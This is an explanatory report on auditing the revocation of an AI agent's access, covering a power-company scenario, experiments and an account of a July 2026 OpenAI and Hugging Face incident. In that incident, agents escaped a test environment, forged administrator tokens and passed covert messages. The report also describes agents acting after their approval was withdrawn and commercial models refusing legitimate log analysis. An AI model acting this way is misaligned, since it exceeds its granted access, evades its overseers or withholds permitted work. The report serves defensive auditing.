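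A tunnel carries one connection inside another. If the AI system reached a substation through a tunnel on a relay machine, the substation's log may show only the relay's address. If a machine inside the company opened the tunnel outward, closing the VPN would not affect it. The auditors can look for long-lived outgoing connections in the firewall's records and match each one to a program on the machine that opened it. They then have to stop the program that runs the tunnel and whatever restarts it, or the tunnel may reopen.

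Equipment makers and repair contractors often have their own remote support tools. These may connect the substation to the vendor's cloud service, where the vendor's settings determine who can use them. Disabling an account in the power company's directory may therefore leave the AI system's access in place. The company has to remove the AI system's permission in the vendor's service, change any password for unattended access, end open sessions and ask the vendor for the connection history. If the tool was installed only for the emergency, uninstalling it is simpler.

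### Scheduled tasks and other triggers

For each scheduled task, the auditors need to know what triggers it, when it will next run, which account it runs under and which program it starts. They also have to read that program, because a nightly maintenance job may look the same as before the storm while running a script that the AI system changed. Comparing the script with the copy in the backup would reveal the change.

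On Linux and similar systems, a program called cron starts jobs at set times. Each account can have its own cron list, and other lists apply to the whole system. Jobs can also be in a separate queue for one-time tasks or in the timers of systemd, which manages background programs on many Linux machines. Checking only the AI system's own cron list would miss jobs scheduled anywhere else. Locking the account's password usually does not stop its cron jobs.

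Windows tasks can start at a set time, when the machine starts, when somebody logs in or when a particular event appears in a log. A task can run under the operating system's own account, so it may continue after the company deletes the account that created it. Windows can record the creation of tasks in its security log, but only if an administrator had already turned on that kind of auditing, so a log with no such entries may mean that auditing was off.

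A cloud trigger can start a program on a schedule, when a file arrives or when a message enters a queue. The program usually runs under its own role, and removing the AI system's account leaves both the trigger and the role in place. Auditors should list the triggers in every region and cloud account that the AI system could reach, because a console often shows only one region at a time.

A build pipeline is a series of jobs that test and install software, often whenever somebody changes the code. It may hold credentials that can change live servers. If the AI system could edit the pipeline's instructions, it could use those credentials without seeing them. The auditors should examine scheduled builds, unfinished runs and changes on every branch of the code, since an instruction on a side branch could also start a job. They should also check what the pipeline installed during the emergency.

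For webhooks, the auditors check the sending service's list of addresses and the programs that its messages start. Some addresses contain a secret, and anyone who knows the address can start the program. Removing the AI system's subscription doesn't stop another program that has the address from using it, so the company has to replace the address and check that the old one no longer works.

A job can also start because a regular signal has stopped. For example, the AI system might have set up a second server to take over the line tests if the first sent no signal for ten minutes. This is a reasonable precaution during a storm, but shutting down the first server then restarts the tests. Lu's rule is to disable such a job before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first.

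To find these jobs, the auditors have to look for programs that check whether a signal has stopped, a login has failed or a file is missing. In the power company's case, the signal might depend on the AI system's token, so even revoking that token could start the second server. If the company cannot examine the second server in time, it can cut that server's connection to the substations before touching the first.

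The auditors should disable a suspicious task before deleting it, and keep a copy of its settings and script as evidence. If the control room wants to keep useful tasks, such as the line tests, somebody has to approve them again under an ordinary account.

### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest for any single item of access.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
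|---|---|---|
| A provider's statement | The provider reports that it has taken a step, such as replacing a certificate. | The provider may be unable to see what the AI system created inside the company. |
| A configuration record | A setting had a certain value when somebody read it. | A server may still be using an older copy, or a session may have started before the change. |
| A log from the receiving system | Certain requests arrived, and the system accepted or refused them. | The log may be incomplete, or nobody may have tried the old access. |
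| A failed attempt to use the old access | This credential did not work on this server, from this machine, at this time. | The attempt may have failed for an unrelated reason. |
| A rebuild from clean sources | Nothing left on the old machine can run, even if nobody ever found it. | Copied passwords and jobs on other machines survive. |

Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* argues against relying on the provider. After an intrusion, the software supplier ConnectWise could disable its own connections but could not determine what had happened in every customer's systems. The article therefore recommends checking logs from the customer's side and trying to gain access. The AI system's own report is weaker evidence than anything in the table. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive would treat it as a claim and rely on the log of the system that received the agent's requests,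 kept where the agent cannot reach it.

A failed attempt to use a revoked credential is convincing only if the auditors can rule out other causes. For example, a firewall might block an auditor's laptop from reaching a substation but let the AI system's machine through. The auditors should therefore make the attempt from the AI system's usual machine, with the AI system itself stopped. Before the revocation, they check that a harmless request, such as reading a voltage, succeeds with the old credential. Afterwards, they repeat the request with the old credential and with a valid one. If only the valid one works, the network and the substation's server are probably not the cause of the failure. The server's log should also record that it refused the old credential because of the revocation.

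The auditors need copies of the old credentials to run these tests, and each copy is another secret to protect. Keeping the copies in a sealed store that records every use would limit the danger.

A rebuild is the only evidence in the table that covers things nobody found. The October recommendations, as National Law Review summarizes them, include rebuilding an agent from verified copies of the model, its software and its tool settings before restarting it. The power company would also need to reinstall the outage-management server from the supplier's original software and restore only the data from a backup, because restoring a full backup from the second day of the storm could bring back the extra account.

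Rebuilding every machine would be expensive, and taking a substation's control computer out of service has its own risks. It makes sense to rebuild the servers where the AI system had administrator rights, because it could have changed almost anything there, including the tools that list accounts and scheduled tasks. Where the system could only read a service's data, checking the logs and testing that its old login fails may be enough to confirm that its access has ended.

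### Watching and signing off

Tests cover the access that the auditors know about. Monitoring may reveal access they missed, but only if it is used while they are watching and leaves a record. Sending the agent's network traffic through a single monitored gateway can produce better records. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends this to organizations that train or test highly capable agents. At the power company, the gateway's records would not show a job that runs entirely inside a substation, so the auditors also need to monitor the substation's own logs.

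The auditors should set alerts for any login with the AI system's old accounts, any use of its old keys and any change to the permissions they have removed. A refused login ten days later would be good evidence that the revocation works on the server that refused it. It would also show that some program is still trying to use the credential. The auditors have to find that program, because it may have other credentials that still work.

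The length of the window should depend on which jobs could exist, and the next run times in the inventory set a minimum. To find unknown jobs sooner, the auditors can run an isolated copy of a server with its clock moved forward a month. This may reveal a job on that server, but not one started by a cloud service elsewhere.

The person who signs should be someone who did not grant the access, revoke it or write the tests. Lu recommends a verifier whose criteria and records cannot be changed by the agent or by the software that carried out the shutdown. The verifier looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access, and records anything unresolved. The October recommendations also call for humans to verify key facts and for cross-checks by models from outside the agent's model family. At the power company, a second copy of the same AI system would be a poor verifier because it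 could repeat the first one's mistakes.

AWS recommends combining automated analysis with human review, since a program can scan every account each day but a person has to judge whether someone still needs a permission. It also recommends keeping dated findings, a record of what staff did about them and a sign-off for each review. These records should let another auditor repeat the checks.

### A revocation drill

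A company can find many of these problems before an emergency by deliberately revoking access. Eurasia Review proposes a drill in which the company first lists its software identities, what each can access and who can suspend it at any hour. The company then disconnects a provider and tests whether existing tokens, new credentials, administrator roles and open sessions still work. Finally, it restores the service and checks that the unauthorized permissions have not returned.

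The power company could run this drill with a test agent and the same kinds of access as in the storm. While the access is still valid, the team sends a harmless read request through each path every ten seconds. At a chosen time, it revokes all the access and keeps sending the requests. The main result is the time of the last successful request on each path. The team might find that the login service stops issuing new tokens after five seconds, the outage-management software accepts an old token for another 50 minutes, and one substation connection stays open until an engineer closes it by hand.

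The drill should cover every connected service, even if the company plans to isolate the agent's machine. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The drill can also measure how well the auditors search. One team plants 20 harmless leftovers, such as an extra account, an SSH key in another user's list of authorized keys, and a monthly job that only writes a line to a file. A second team, which does not know what or where they are, searches for them. The share it finds is a rough estimate of its success rate in a real audit. Some of the leftovers should be on machines missing from the usual inventory, or the estimate will be too high.

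Disconnecting a real service can interrupt essential work, so Eurasia Review recommends that the exercise include a reduced mode of operation and a way for people to make decisions. The power company should choose a calm day, have staff ready to dispatch crews by phone and keep test commands away from live breakers. It should also measure how long restoration takes, because a company that cannot restore legitimate access quickly may hesitate to revoke it in a real emergency.

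### The power company's audit in numbers

In a hypothetical example, the login service issues the AI system a 60-minute token at 11:50, and the company revokes it at 12:00. The outage-management software checks only the token's signature and expiry time, so it may accept the token until 12:50. The revocation request may therefore have worked even if the software accepts the token in a test at 12:20. A rejection at 12:55 would not show that the request had worked, since the token would have expired by then anyway.

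If the auditors did not know when the service issued the last token, they would have to assume it was issued just before noon and wait until 13:00. Some servers accept tokens for a few minutes after expiry, in case their clocks differ. An allowance of five minutes would move the safe time to 13:05. These times assume that the AI system has no working refresh token.

The auditors then watch for 72 hours and see nothing. Suppose a hidden job runs once a month, at a time they do not know. Three days are a tenth of a 30-day month, so there is about a 90% chance that the job will not run during the watch.

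The quiet watch should therefore hardly change their opinion. If they thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of such a job, the chance afterwards is:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18

Three days of watching have reduced the chance from 20% to about 18%. A 31-day watch would include at least one run of any monthly job, but the auditors would still need a log that records that run.

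The inventory has a similar weakness. Suppose the AI system left 20 items behind, and the auditors have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Even with this high success rate, they have about a 64% chance of missing at least one item. To have a 95% chance of finding everything, they would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each item.

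A second search could help a lot. If another team also found each item with probability 0.95, independently of the first team, the chance that both missed a given item would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Together they would have about a 95% chance of finding all 20. In practice, both teams may miss the same account because it is on a server that neither knew about, so the second team should work from different records, such as network traffic instead of account lists.

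The 95% success rate is uncertain. If it came from a drill in which the team found 19 of 20 planted items, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, and the chance of finding all 20 real items would then be about 0.3%.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many items both missed. Suppose one team finds 16 items, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 16, or 75%. If its 15 items are also 75% of the total, the total is about 20. The teams have found 19 different items between them, so they have probably missed about one. This estimate will be too low if some items are hard for both teams to find, as a deliberately hidden account would be.

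The head of security therefore cannot honestly certify that no access remains. A statement that the evidence supports would list the servers and credentials the auditors tested, the sessions they closed and the jobs they disabled. It would give 13:05 on Tuesday, not noon, as the time after which the outage-management software should have rejected the old tokens. If the contractor cannot list its pending jobs, the statement should describe the result for the dispatch system as indeterminate and name the person who accepted that risk. If the head of security has to sign on Friday, after the 72-hour watch, the statement should also list a possible hidden monthly job as an open risk.

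## Experiments on revoking an AI agent's access

The audit must check more than the login service because a server may keep allowing access after every earlier record shows a successful revocation. Liu and colleagues deliberately produced this failure on 16 rented machines in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways. The others ran the login service Keycloak and its database, two receivers that pass revocation notices to the gateways, a file service, a database service, the program that made the test calls, and the program that controlled the fault.

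### A revocation that stopped halfway

Receiver A passed notices to four of the gateways and receiver B to the other four. The researchers prepared 225 calls, each of which would create one file or write one database row if a gateway allowed it. They sent 113 calls through receiver A's gateways and 112 through receiver B's.

The researchers then ran 30 blocks of three phases each. In the normal phase, they opened a session in Keycloak, ended it, waited for the gateways to install the refusal and made all 225 calls. In the fault phase, they did the same, except that a firewall rule stopped receiver B from contacting its four gateways. The rule blocked nothing else, so Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the calls could still reach the gateways and the services behind them. In the recovery phase, they removed the rule, waited for the missing receipts and repeated the calls. They counted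 effects by inspecting the files and the database, without relying on the gateways' replies.

In every fault phase, receiver B acknowledged and stored the notice, and the delivery appeared successful on Keycloak's side. But receiver B's gateways allowed all 112 of their calls, or 49.78% of the total, and every one took effect. Over 30 blocks, this produced 1,680 unwanted files and 1,680 unwanted rows. None of the 6,750 calls in the normal phases or the 6,750 in the recovery phases had any effect. The gateways were therefore able to enforce a revocation, and the failure was between receiver B and its gateways.

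The researchers fixed the 49.78% share in advance by choosing which calls went through the gateways they would cut off. If receiver B had served two gateways instead of four, about a quarter of the calls would have succeeded. The experiment shows that this failure can happen while the delivery records look normal, but not how common it is. A second run on 16 newly set-up machines gave exactly the same counts, so a mistake in setting up the first machines is an unlikely explanation. The second run doesn't show how common the failure is either, because the same team used the same software, layout and fault.

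In a smaller test, the researchers used Open Policy Agent, an independently maintained program, in place of the gateway's own code for deciding whether to allow a call. They cut off updates for file calls only. All 112 file calls took effect and all 113 database calls failed, so the problem was not limited to the team's own gateway code.

A second delivery route may not repair the gap. Keycloak can push a notice to a receiver or let the receiver collect it, and both methods worked when the rest of the path was working. But Keycloak stops holding a pushed notice for collection once the receiver has acknowledged it. Liu and colleagues name three possible remedies: starting a repair when a gateway's receipt is missing, also offering revocations through an independent source, or keeping each notice pending until the gateways have enforced it.

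### How running agents respond

The 225 calls followed a fixed list, but an agent can change its plan when a gateway refuses a request. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a live agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: intact access, a full revocation, and a revocation that the receivers stored but some gateways never installed. The revocation came after the agent's first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result.

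| | Full revocation | Partial revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls arises partly because the agent stopped soon after a refusal, making fewer than two further calls per run on average, compared with about 19 when its access worked. The totals therefore do not measure how much harm a revocation prevents. Two of the 18 runs with leftover access also changed nothing, since an agent may use its access only to read data.

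The agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks, so the test is a poor guide to what a more capable system would do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while their approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each of 18 tasks, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

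When the agent received no notice of the revocation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet 5.5 in none. Two weaker models still made unauthorized changes in runs with a notice, Gemma 4 31B in 10 of 36 and Qwen2.5-7B in 15 of 36, although in most of Qwen's cases the model had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

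Some of the agents that received no notice had no way to discover that their approval had changed. In 14 of the 36 runs, however, they could have found out using the tools they already had for reading data. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did in 9. When the agents also had a tool for checking whether their approval was still valid, GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in approval in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell to 2. Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 runs and still had 22 unauthorized completions.

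Telling the AI system that its emergency access has ended is therefore worthwhile, but the power company also needs a check at the service that carries out the order. In these tests, no unauthorized change went through when the services checked the approval at the moment of the change. That result was guaranteed, because the services and the scoring program applied the same rule.

A test with coding agents better shows how such a check affects the agent's work. Three models fixed software bugs and tried to publish the result to a live system after Santos-Grueiro had silently withdrawn their permission. All 12 attempts succeeded when the publishing service did not check the permission, and all 12 failed when it did. In 11 of the 12 refused runs, the agent published to a test system instead, which its instructions and a separate permission allowed. A refusal at a substation could similarly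 leave the AI system free to draft a work order for somebody to approve.

A failed revocation can also go unnoticed when the agent's work succeeds. On three tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench, the official scoring program gave full marks to agents that had acted after losing their approval, because it examined only the final state of the database. The power company's dashboard has the same weakness if it shows only that crews arrived and lines returned to service.

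### Declaring a revocation complete too early

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding when a revocation is complete. They tested the rules on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The first rule required only a stored notice and accepted all eight, so it was wrong seven times. The second required a receipt from every gateway and was wrong five times. In three of those five, a forbidden effect had occurred, in one the observation window was still open, and in one nobody had recorded the effects. The third, used by their monitoring program, also checks the effects and made no errors.

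These results are not error rates for real systems, because the researchers wrote the cases to test their own program and made the comparison afterwards. A program that applies their definition of completion will naturally produce verdicts that match it. The five cases are more useful as a list of problems that remain possible after every gateway has sent a receipt. The extra checking was fast. With 1,024 gateways, the program took about four seconds to store all the receipts and usually less than a hundredth of a second to produce a verdict.

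Two of the team's predictions failed. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the team tested a method that sends each notice directly and also lets gateways recover missed notices by another route. With the direct route to 20% of the gateways blocked, the method let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly checked a central log. It used 8.0 messages per gateway, just below the limit of 8.1 the researchers had set beforehand. With 50% blocked, it still let through only 1.7 outdated calls per gateway, but it failed the test because it needed 9.5 messages. A power company with a few dozen gateways might well accept the extra messages, since one unwanted switching order could do far more damage than some added network traffic.

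The other prediction was that a risk-based schedule would reduce two measures of harm by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. Across 204 runs of benchmark tasks, both measures were slightly worse under the risk-based schedule, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Work scheduled before the revocation

A gateway that refuses new calls may not stop work that a service has already accepted. Khan found in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) that runs in common agent frameworks can still have effects after they are cancelled. Zhu and Wang tested which step in their shutdown procedure prevents such effects. In each test, a worker program had scheduled an action under the old grant before the researchers intervened.

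| Intervention | Tests | Result of the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the run and receive an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retire the grant in the central ledger | 1 | Accepted |
| Retire the grant and install a barrier at the service | 2 | Refused in both |
| Do both, then restart the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| Do both while another process holds an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

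The worker sent the same kind of action each time, and the service refused it only when the barrier was in place. So ending the emergency grant in the power company's own records would not be enough.

These seven tests are part of a suite of 17, and all 17 ended as the researchers expected. In two of the other tests, a service supplied no evidence or had no barrier, and the verdict was "indeterminate". In another, a job continued after the researchers moved it to a second grant that was current and sufficient on its own.

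A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 outcomes. The researchers then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the cut-off, and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that they wouldn't expose the changes. The program rejected all 44 altered versions, so it was checking the order and meaning of the events as well as the fingerprints.

Zhu and Wang wrote the procedure, the tests and the expected results themselves. Everything ran locally, and the "effects" were harmless entries in a record. The tests show that the program follows its rules in these 17 situations, but they involved no real cloud provider or agent platform. It is still unknown whether a contractor's dispatch system could install such a barrier.

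### How long revocation takes in cloud services

Liu and colleagues waited for the gateways before making their calls, so their main experiment does not show how long an ordinary revocation takes. Measurements of commercial cloud services fill part of this gap. Aikido's 23-minute figure comes from ten trials over two days, with three to five requests per second after each deletion (Leon, 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). The security company ERNW measured delays in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service (Insinuator, 2026, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*). Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives Google's own estimates.

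Two papers report measurements of gateways built for fast revocation. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that checks for revocations every five seconds before it carries out an agent's requests. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a login to a decoy server triggers revocation automatically.

| Change | Time until access ends | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Leon |
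| Deleting a newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Editing a Google Cloud access policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Google Cloud |
| Removing a member from a Google group | Typically several minutes, possibly hours | Google Cloud |
| Security events in Entra ID, for SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds | Insinuator |
| The same events, for Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes | Insinuator |
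| Revoking a permission at the experimental broker | 2.6 seconds on average, 5.2 at most | *Sovereign Execution Broker* |
| Automatic revocation after a decoy login | 0.3 seconds in a single observation | *Optional Traps* |

The broker's average delay is about half its checking interval, as expected if revocations arrive at random times between checks. An operator could shorten the delay by checking more often, but customers of a large cloud service usually have no such setting. Leon found no way to speed up the deletion of a Google API key or confirm that it had finished, although the console displayed a notice that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google first declined to treat the delay as a security problem, then reopened the report at its highest priority on May 22, 2026.

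Google's servers also did not all stop accepting the key at the same time. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. This is a problem for an auditor who tries an old key once and sees it fail. If 5% of requests still succeed, and each has the same independent chance, the probability that ten in a row all fail is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Ten refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the key no longer works anywhere. Location also affected the results. In a separate set of trials, a machine in Southeast Asia had a median success rate of 22% over the whole period, compared with about 49% for machines in the United States and Europe. Leon recommends treating a deleted key as live for 30 minutes. The auditors should wait at least that long and then test repeatedly from the AI system's usual machine.

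Google's usage graph groups requests made with any deleted API key under one "unknown" label, which makes later monitoring harder. Auditors who see a refused request there cannot tell from the graph whether it used the AI system's key or another deleted key that some forgotten program still sends.

In Microsoft's case, the larger problem is that few services support fast revocation. ERNW inspected tokens for 740 Microsoft services and other resources and found support in only 33. Elsewhere, a token could keep working for up to 90 minutes. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which companies use to store passwords and keys. Even when a service supported fast revocation, Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens that it does not cover.

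How quickly access ends may also depend on the type of change. Microsoft's list of events that trigger fast revocation includes disabling an account and resetting its password, but not removing a role, and ERNW did not test removing a role. If the night shift gave the AI system's existing account an administrator role, the company should not assume that removing the role has the same effect as disabling the account. Google Cloud warns that removing somebody from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them, so an AI system added to an emergency group during a storm may lose that access more slowly than it gained it.

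All these times are rough. ERNW measured each combination of service and event three times, checked every ten seconds whether the token still worked, and describes its results as only indicative. Leon's trials came from a company that sells security products. More frequent requests might have reached a server that accepted the key for longer.

### Applying the results to a substation

Small teams carried out most of these experiments, often on gateways they had written themselves, and they chose which faults to introduce. This is a good way to learn what a particular fault does, but estimating how often revocations fail would require a sample of real revocations, including those that appeared to go smoothly.

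The researchers also knew about all the access that existed. Liu and colleagues had set up all eight gateways, and no agent in their tests had created an account for itself. The experiments therefore support the part of the audit that tests known access, but not the search for unknown access, which has to be tested in drills with deliberately planted leftover access.

None of the experiments used operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as breakers and pumps. Each run of the main experiment made 20,250 calls, which was possible because an unwanted file is easy to delete. A power company cannot test thousands of switching orders on a live grid. It can try harmless requests, such as reading a voltage, but a substation computer may apply different permissions to readings and switching orders. A computer that refuses a reading might therefore still accept an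 order to open a breaker. To test that, the company would need a spare controller with the same software and settings, connected to a dummy breaker.

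## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator rights on OpenAI's servers and on those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and they used software flaws and exposed credentials to leave the test environment and look for the answers. Nobody had granted them this access, for an emergency or any other reason. OpenAI had no list of the access they had gained, unlike the researchers in the experiments, who had created all the access themselves and knew where to look for it.

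OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the response. It describes two clean-ups. Agents were back on the internet within three days of the first. During the second, OpenAI found a copy of a model still running six days after staff had reported that every such copy was off.

### The first clean-up

The first clean-up concerned a server that supplies software packages to OpenAI's research machines. Agents had been leaving messages for one another there since May, using an ordinary credential that OpenAI had given them. On June 26 they gained administrator rights and used them to create accounts and install add-ons that ran their commands. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on July 4 the server failed under the load, and the next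 day responders found signs that somebody had taken it over.

OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. It then replaced the whole server, which was safer than deleting accounts one by one. OpenAI says responders found one unauthorized account, but its timeline lists two that agents created on June 26. If the new server started with a clean list of users, neither account existed on it and the difference hardly matters.

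A rebuilt server went into service early on July 6. New research jobs no longer received the credential that many jobs had shared, and the server blocked the requests that agents had used to become administrators. Shortly before 13:00 UTC that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 35 hours after the three failures, an agent reached a public website.

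The agents got out and regained access through another flaw in the same software, one that OpenAI did not know about. The revoked credentials do not seem to have been the problem, so a test of every old password and token on July 7 could have shown that none worked and still have missed the agents' new access.

The clean-up also left in place what the agents had learned to try, because revoking a credential does not change what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained some of these agents during the weeks when the earlier message exchange and internet route were open, and on July 8 the agents found a new way to leave messages. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI executives later said the attempt to end the messaging was not entirely successful.

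The three failed attempts showed only that those three requests did not work. A better check would have been to let similar agents spend a day or two trying to get out of the rebuilt environment before the evaluations resumed, while a separate machine recorded every outgoing connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test that the company now runs continuously, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated.

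A log of outgoing connections would also have been useful after July 8. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it another way. Anyone who looked only at the blocked attempt would have concluded that the controls were working.

### The signing key that agents left behind

On July 13, agents copied the rebuilt server's signing key and used it to make an administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI's timeline shows no response at the time, so nobody revoked anything.

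Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key, along with what they needed to use it, in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They made a new administrator token, and the server accepted that one as well. They could make another token whenever they wanted, so they did not need an implant, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. A search on July 18 for suspicious programs, accounts and scheduled tasks could therefore have found nothing, even though the key could still be used to get in.

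Stopping the agents that stole the key would not have helped either, because the agents that used it on July 19 belonged to a separate test run and their model had been trained differently. Likewise, a power company that replaces its AI system after a storm should not assume that doing so removes leftover credentials. The new system may find them in a shared folder.

OpenAI could have found the forgery by comparing the administrator tokens that the server accepted with those that the login service had issued, and investigating any that the service had not issued. The server should have had records of the July 13 token, since agents used it on eight administrator-only functions within half an hour. Scanning the readable storage for secrets might also have revealed the key, although the agents' copy was encrypted and so harder to recognize.

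On July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, including keys for the package server and credentials for the security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI does not report whether it replaced the 956 secrets. It may well have done so, but the omission is the largest gap in the public record of the clean-up, because only replacing them would make any copies useless. A reviewer could ask for a list of all 956, with the date each was replaced and the result of a test showing that the old value no longer works.

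### The second clean-up

On July 20, responders removed three kinds of things that agents had created or used. Each removal could leave other access in place.

| What responders withdrew | What could remain | A check that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Tokens made with the copied signing key, which need none of these accounts | Try a harmless request with a token signed by the old key |
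| Six workloads that agents had started | Credentials that the workloads had read or passed on | Match every credential within their reach to a replacement date |
| 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Keys and instructions stored elsewhere | Search all storage that agents could write to, including caches |

The agents may have started more than the six workloads. OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion of agent-created workloads and disks at 17:11 on July 19, which was 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs. It does not identify who deleted them. If the agents did, the July 20 count includes only the workloads that were left. Comparing the creation log with the list of running workloads would give the full number.

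Waiting for the agents' access to expire would have taken too long, because on July 9 they had obtained access tokens from the rebuilt server that were valid for a year. These tokens carried few rights, and later attempts to turn them into administrator access failed. But an auditor who assumed that tokens last about an hour would have stopped looking far too early. A list of every token the server had issued, with the latest expiry dates first, would have shown them at the top.

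Besides these removals, OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage, and eventually removed the package server from this research environment. After that, the old signing key and the one-year tokens should no longer have given access to anything there. The report does not mention whether any server elsewhere trusted the same key.

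OpenAI also had to stop the models. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were off, and OpenAI had locked down the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. One more checkpoint from the family, a version of a model saved during training, had been running with little traffic, and OpenAI shut it down on July 29.

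OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint did any harm or had special access, but it shows how a statement that "all" copies are off can be wrong. Either nobody had listed the checkpoint or nobody had checked it. Watching for unusual activity was unlikely to help, since a model that receives few requests produces few records. A more reliable method would be to query every machine that runs models for the weights it has loaded, then investigate any that are not on the permitted list. OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

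### How two rotated credentials linked the investigations

Hugging Face started its clean-up before it knew whose agents it was dealing with. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company fixed the flaws that let the intruder in, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and rotated the affected credentials. It also began rotating other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

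On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to rotate the credentials and learned that it had already rotated two because its own investigation had shown that an intruder took them. The two companies were therefore probably investigating the same intruder.

The match alone did not prove the connection, because somebody else could have taken the same credentials or found them after the agents had copied them. The connection was convincing because Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. Hugging Face could answer OpenAI's question quickly because it knew which secrets it had rotated and why. A power company can keep such a record without storing the old passwords by saving a fingerprint of each one, which is a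 short code computed from the password that others can compare but cannot easily reverse.

OpenAI's account does not include the total number of Hugging Face credentials the company found, or whether the others still worked on July 20. If they did, they had remained valid for a week after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face. Waiting for another company to report a stolen credential is a poor substitute for rotating every credential an intruder could have read.

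Rotation was necessary because copies had already spread beyond either company's control. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team retrieved 510 of 544 objects that agents had placed in two public repositories, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. The two repositories covered less than nine hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign. Deleting the repositories later could not remove the copies that outsiders had made.

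Hugging Face's virtual private network needed more than key rotation. OpenAI reports that agents used a stolen key to enroll an outside machine in it. In many such products, an enrolled machine then has its own key, so replacing the enrollment key does not disconnect it. Hugging Face does not mention this machine in its list of measures, though it may be among the footholds the company removed. An operator can check for such a machine simply by matching each enrolled machine to an owner.

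The clean-up also had to avoid making new copies of credentials. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which referred to live credentials. Commercial models refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. It later noted that none of the credentials had left its systems. An auditor who pastes raw logs into an outside chatbot would lose that assurance.

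### How far the accounts can be trusted

Most of what is known about OpenAI's revocations comes from OpenAI. Its report is credible where it admits failures, such as the decision on June 27 to let the test continue or the checkpoint found on July 29, because the company had little reason to invent them. Its statements that nothing further happened deserve more caution. For instance, OpenAI found no evidence that its other workloads ran a program that agents had tampered with, but that finding is only as reliable as the logs, which came from systems where agents had been administrators.

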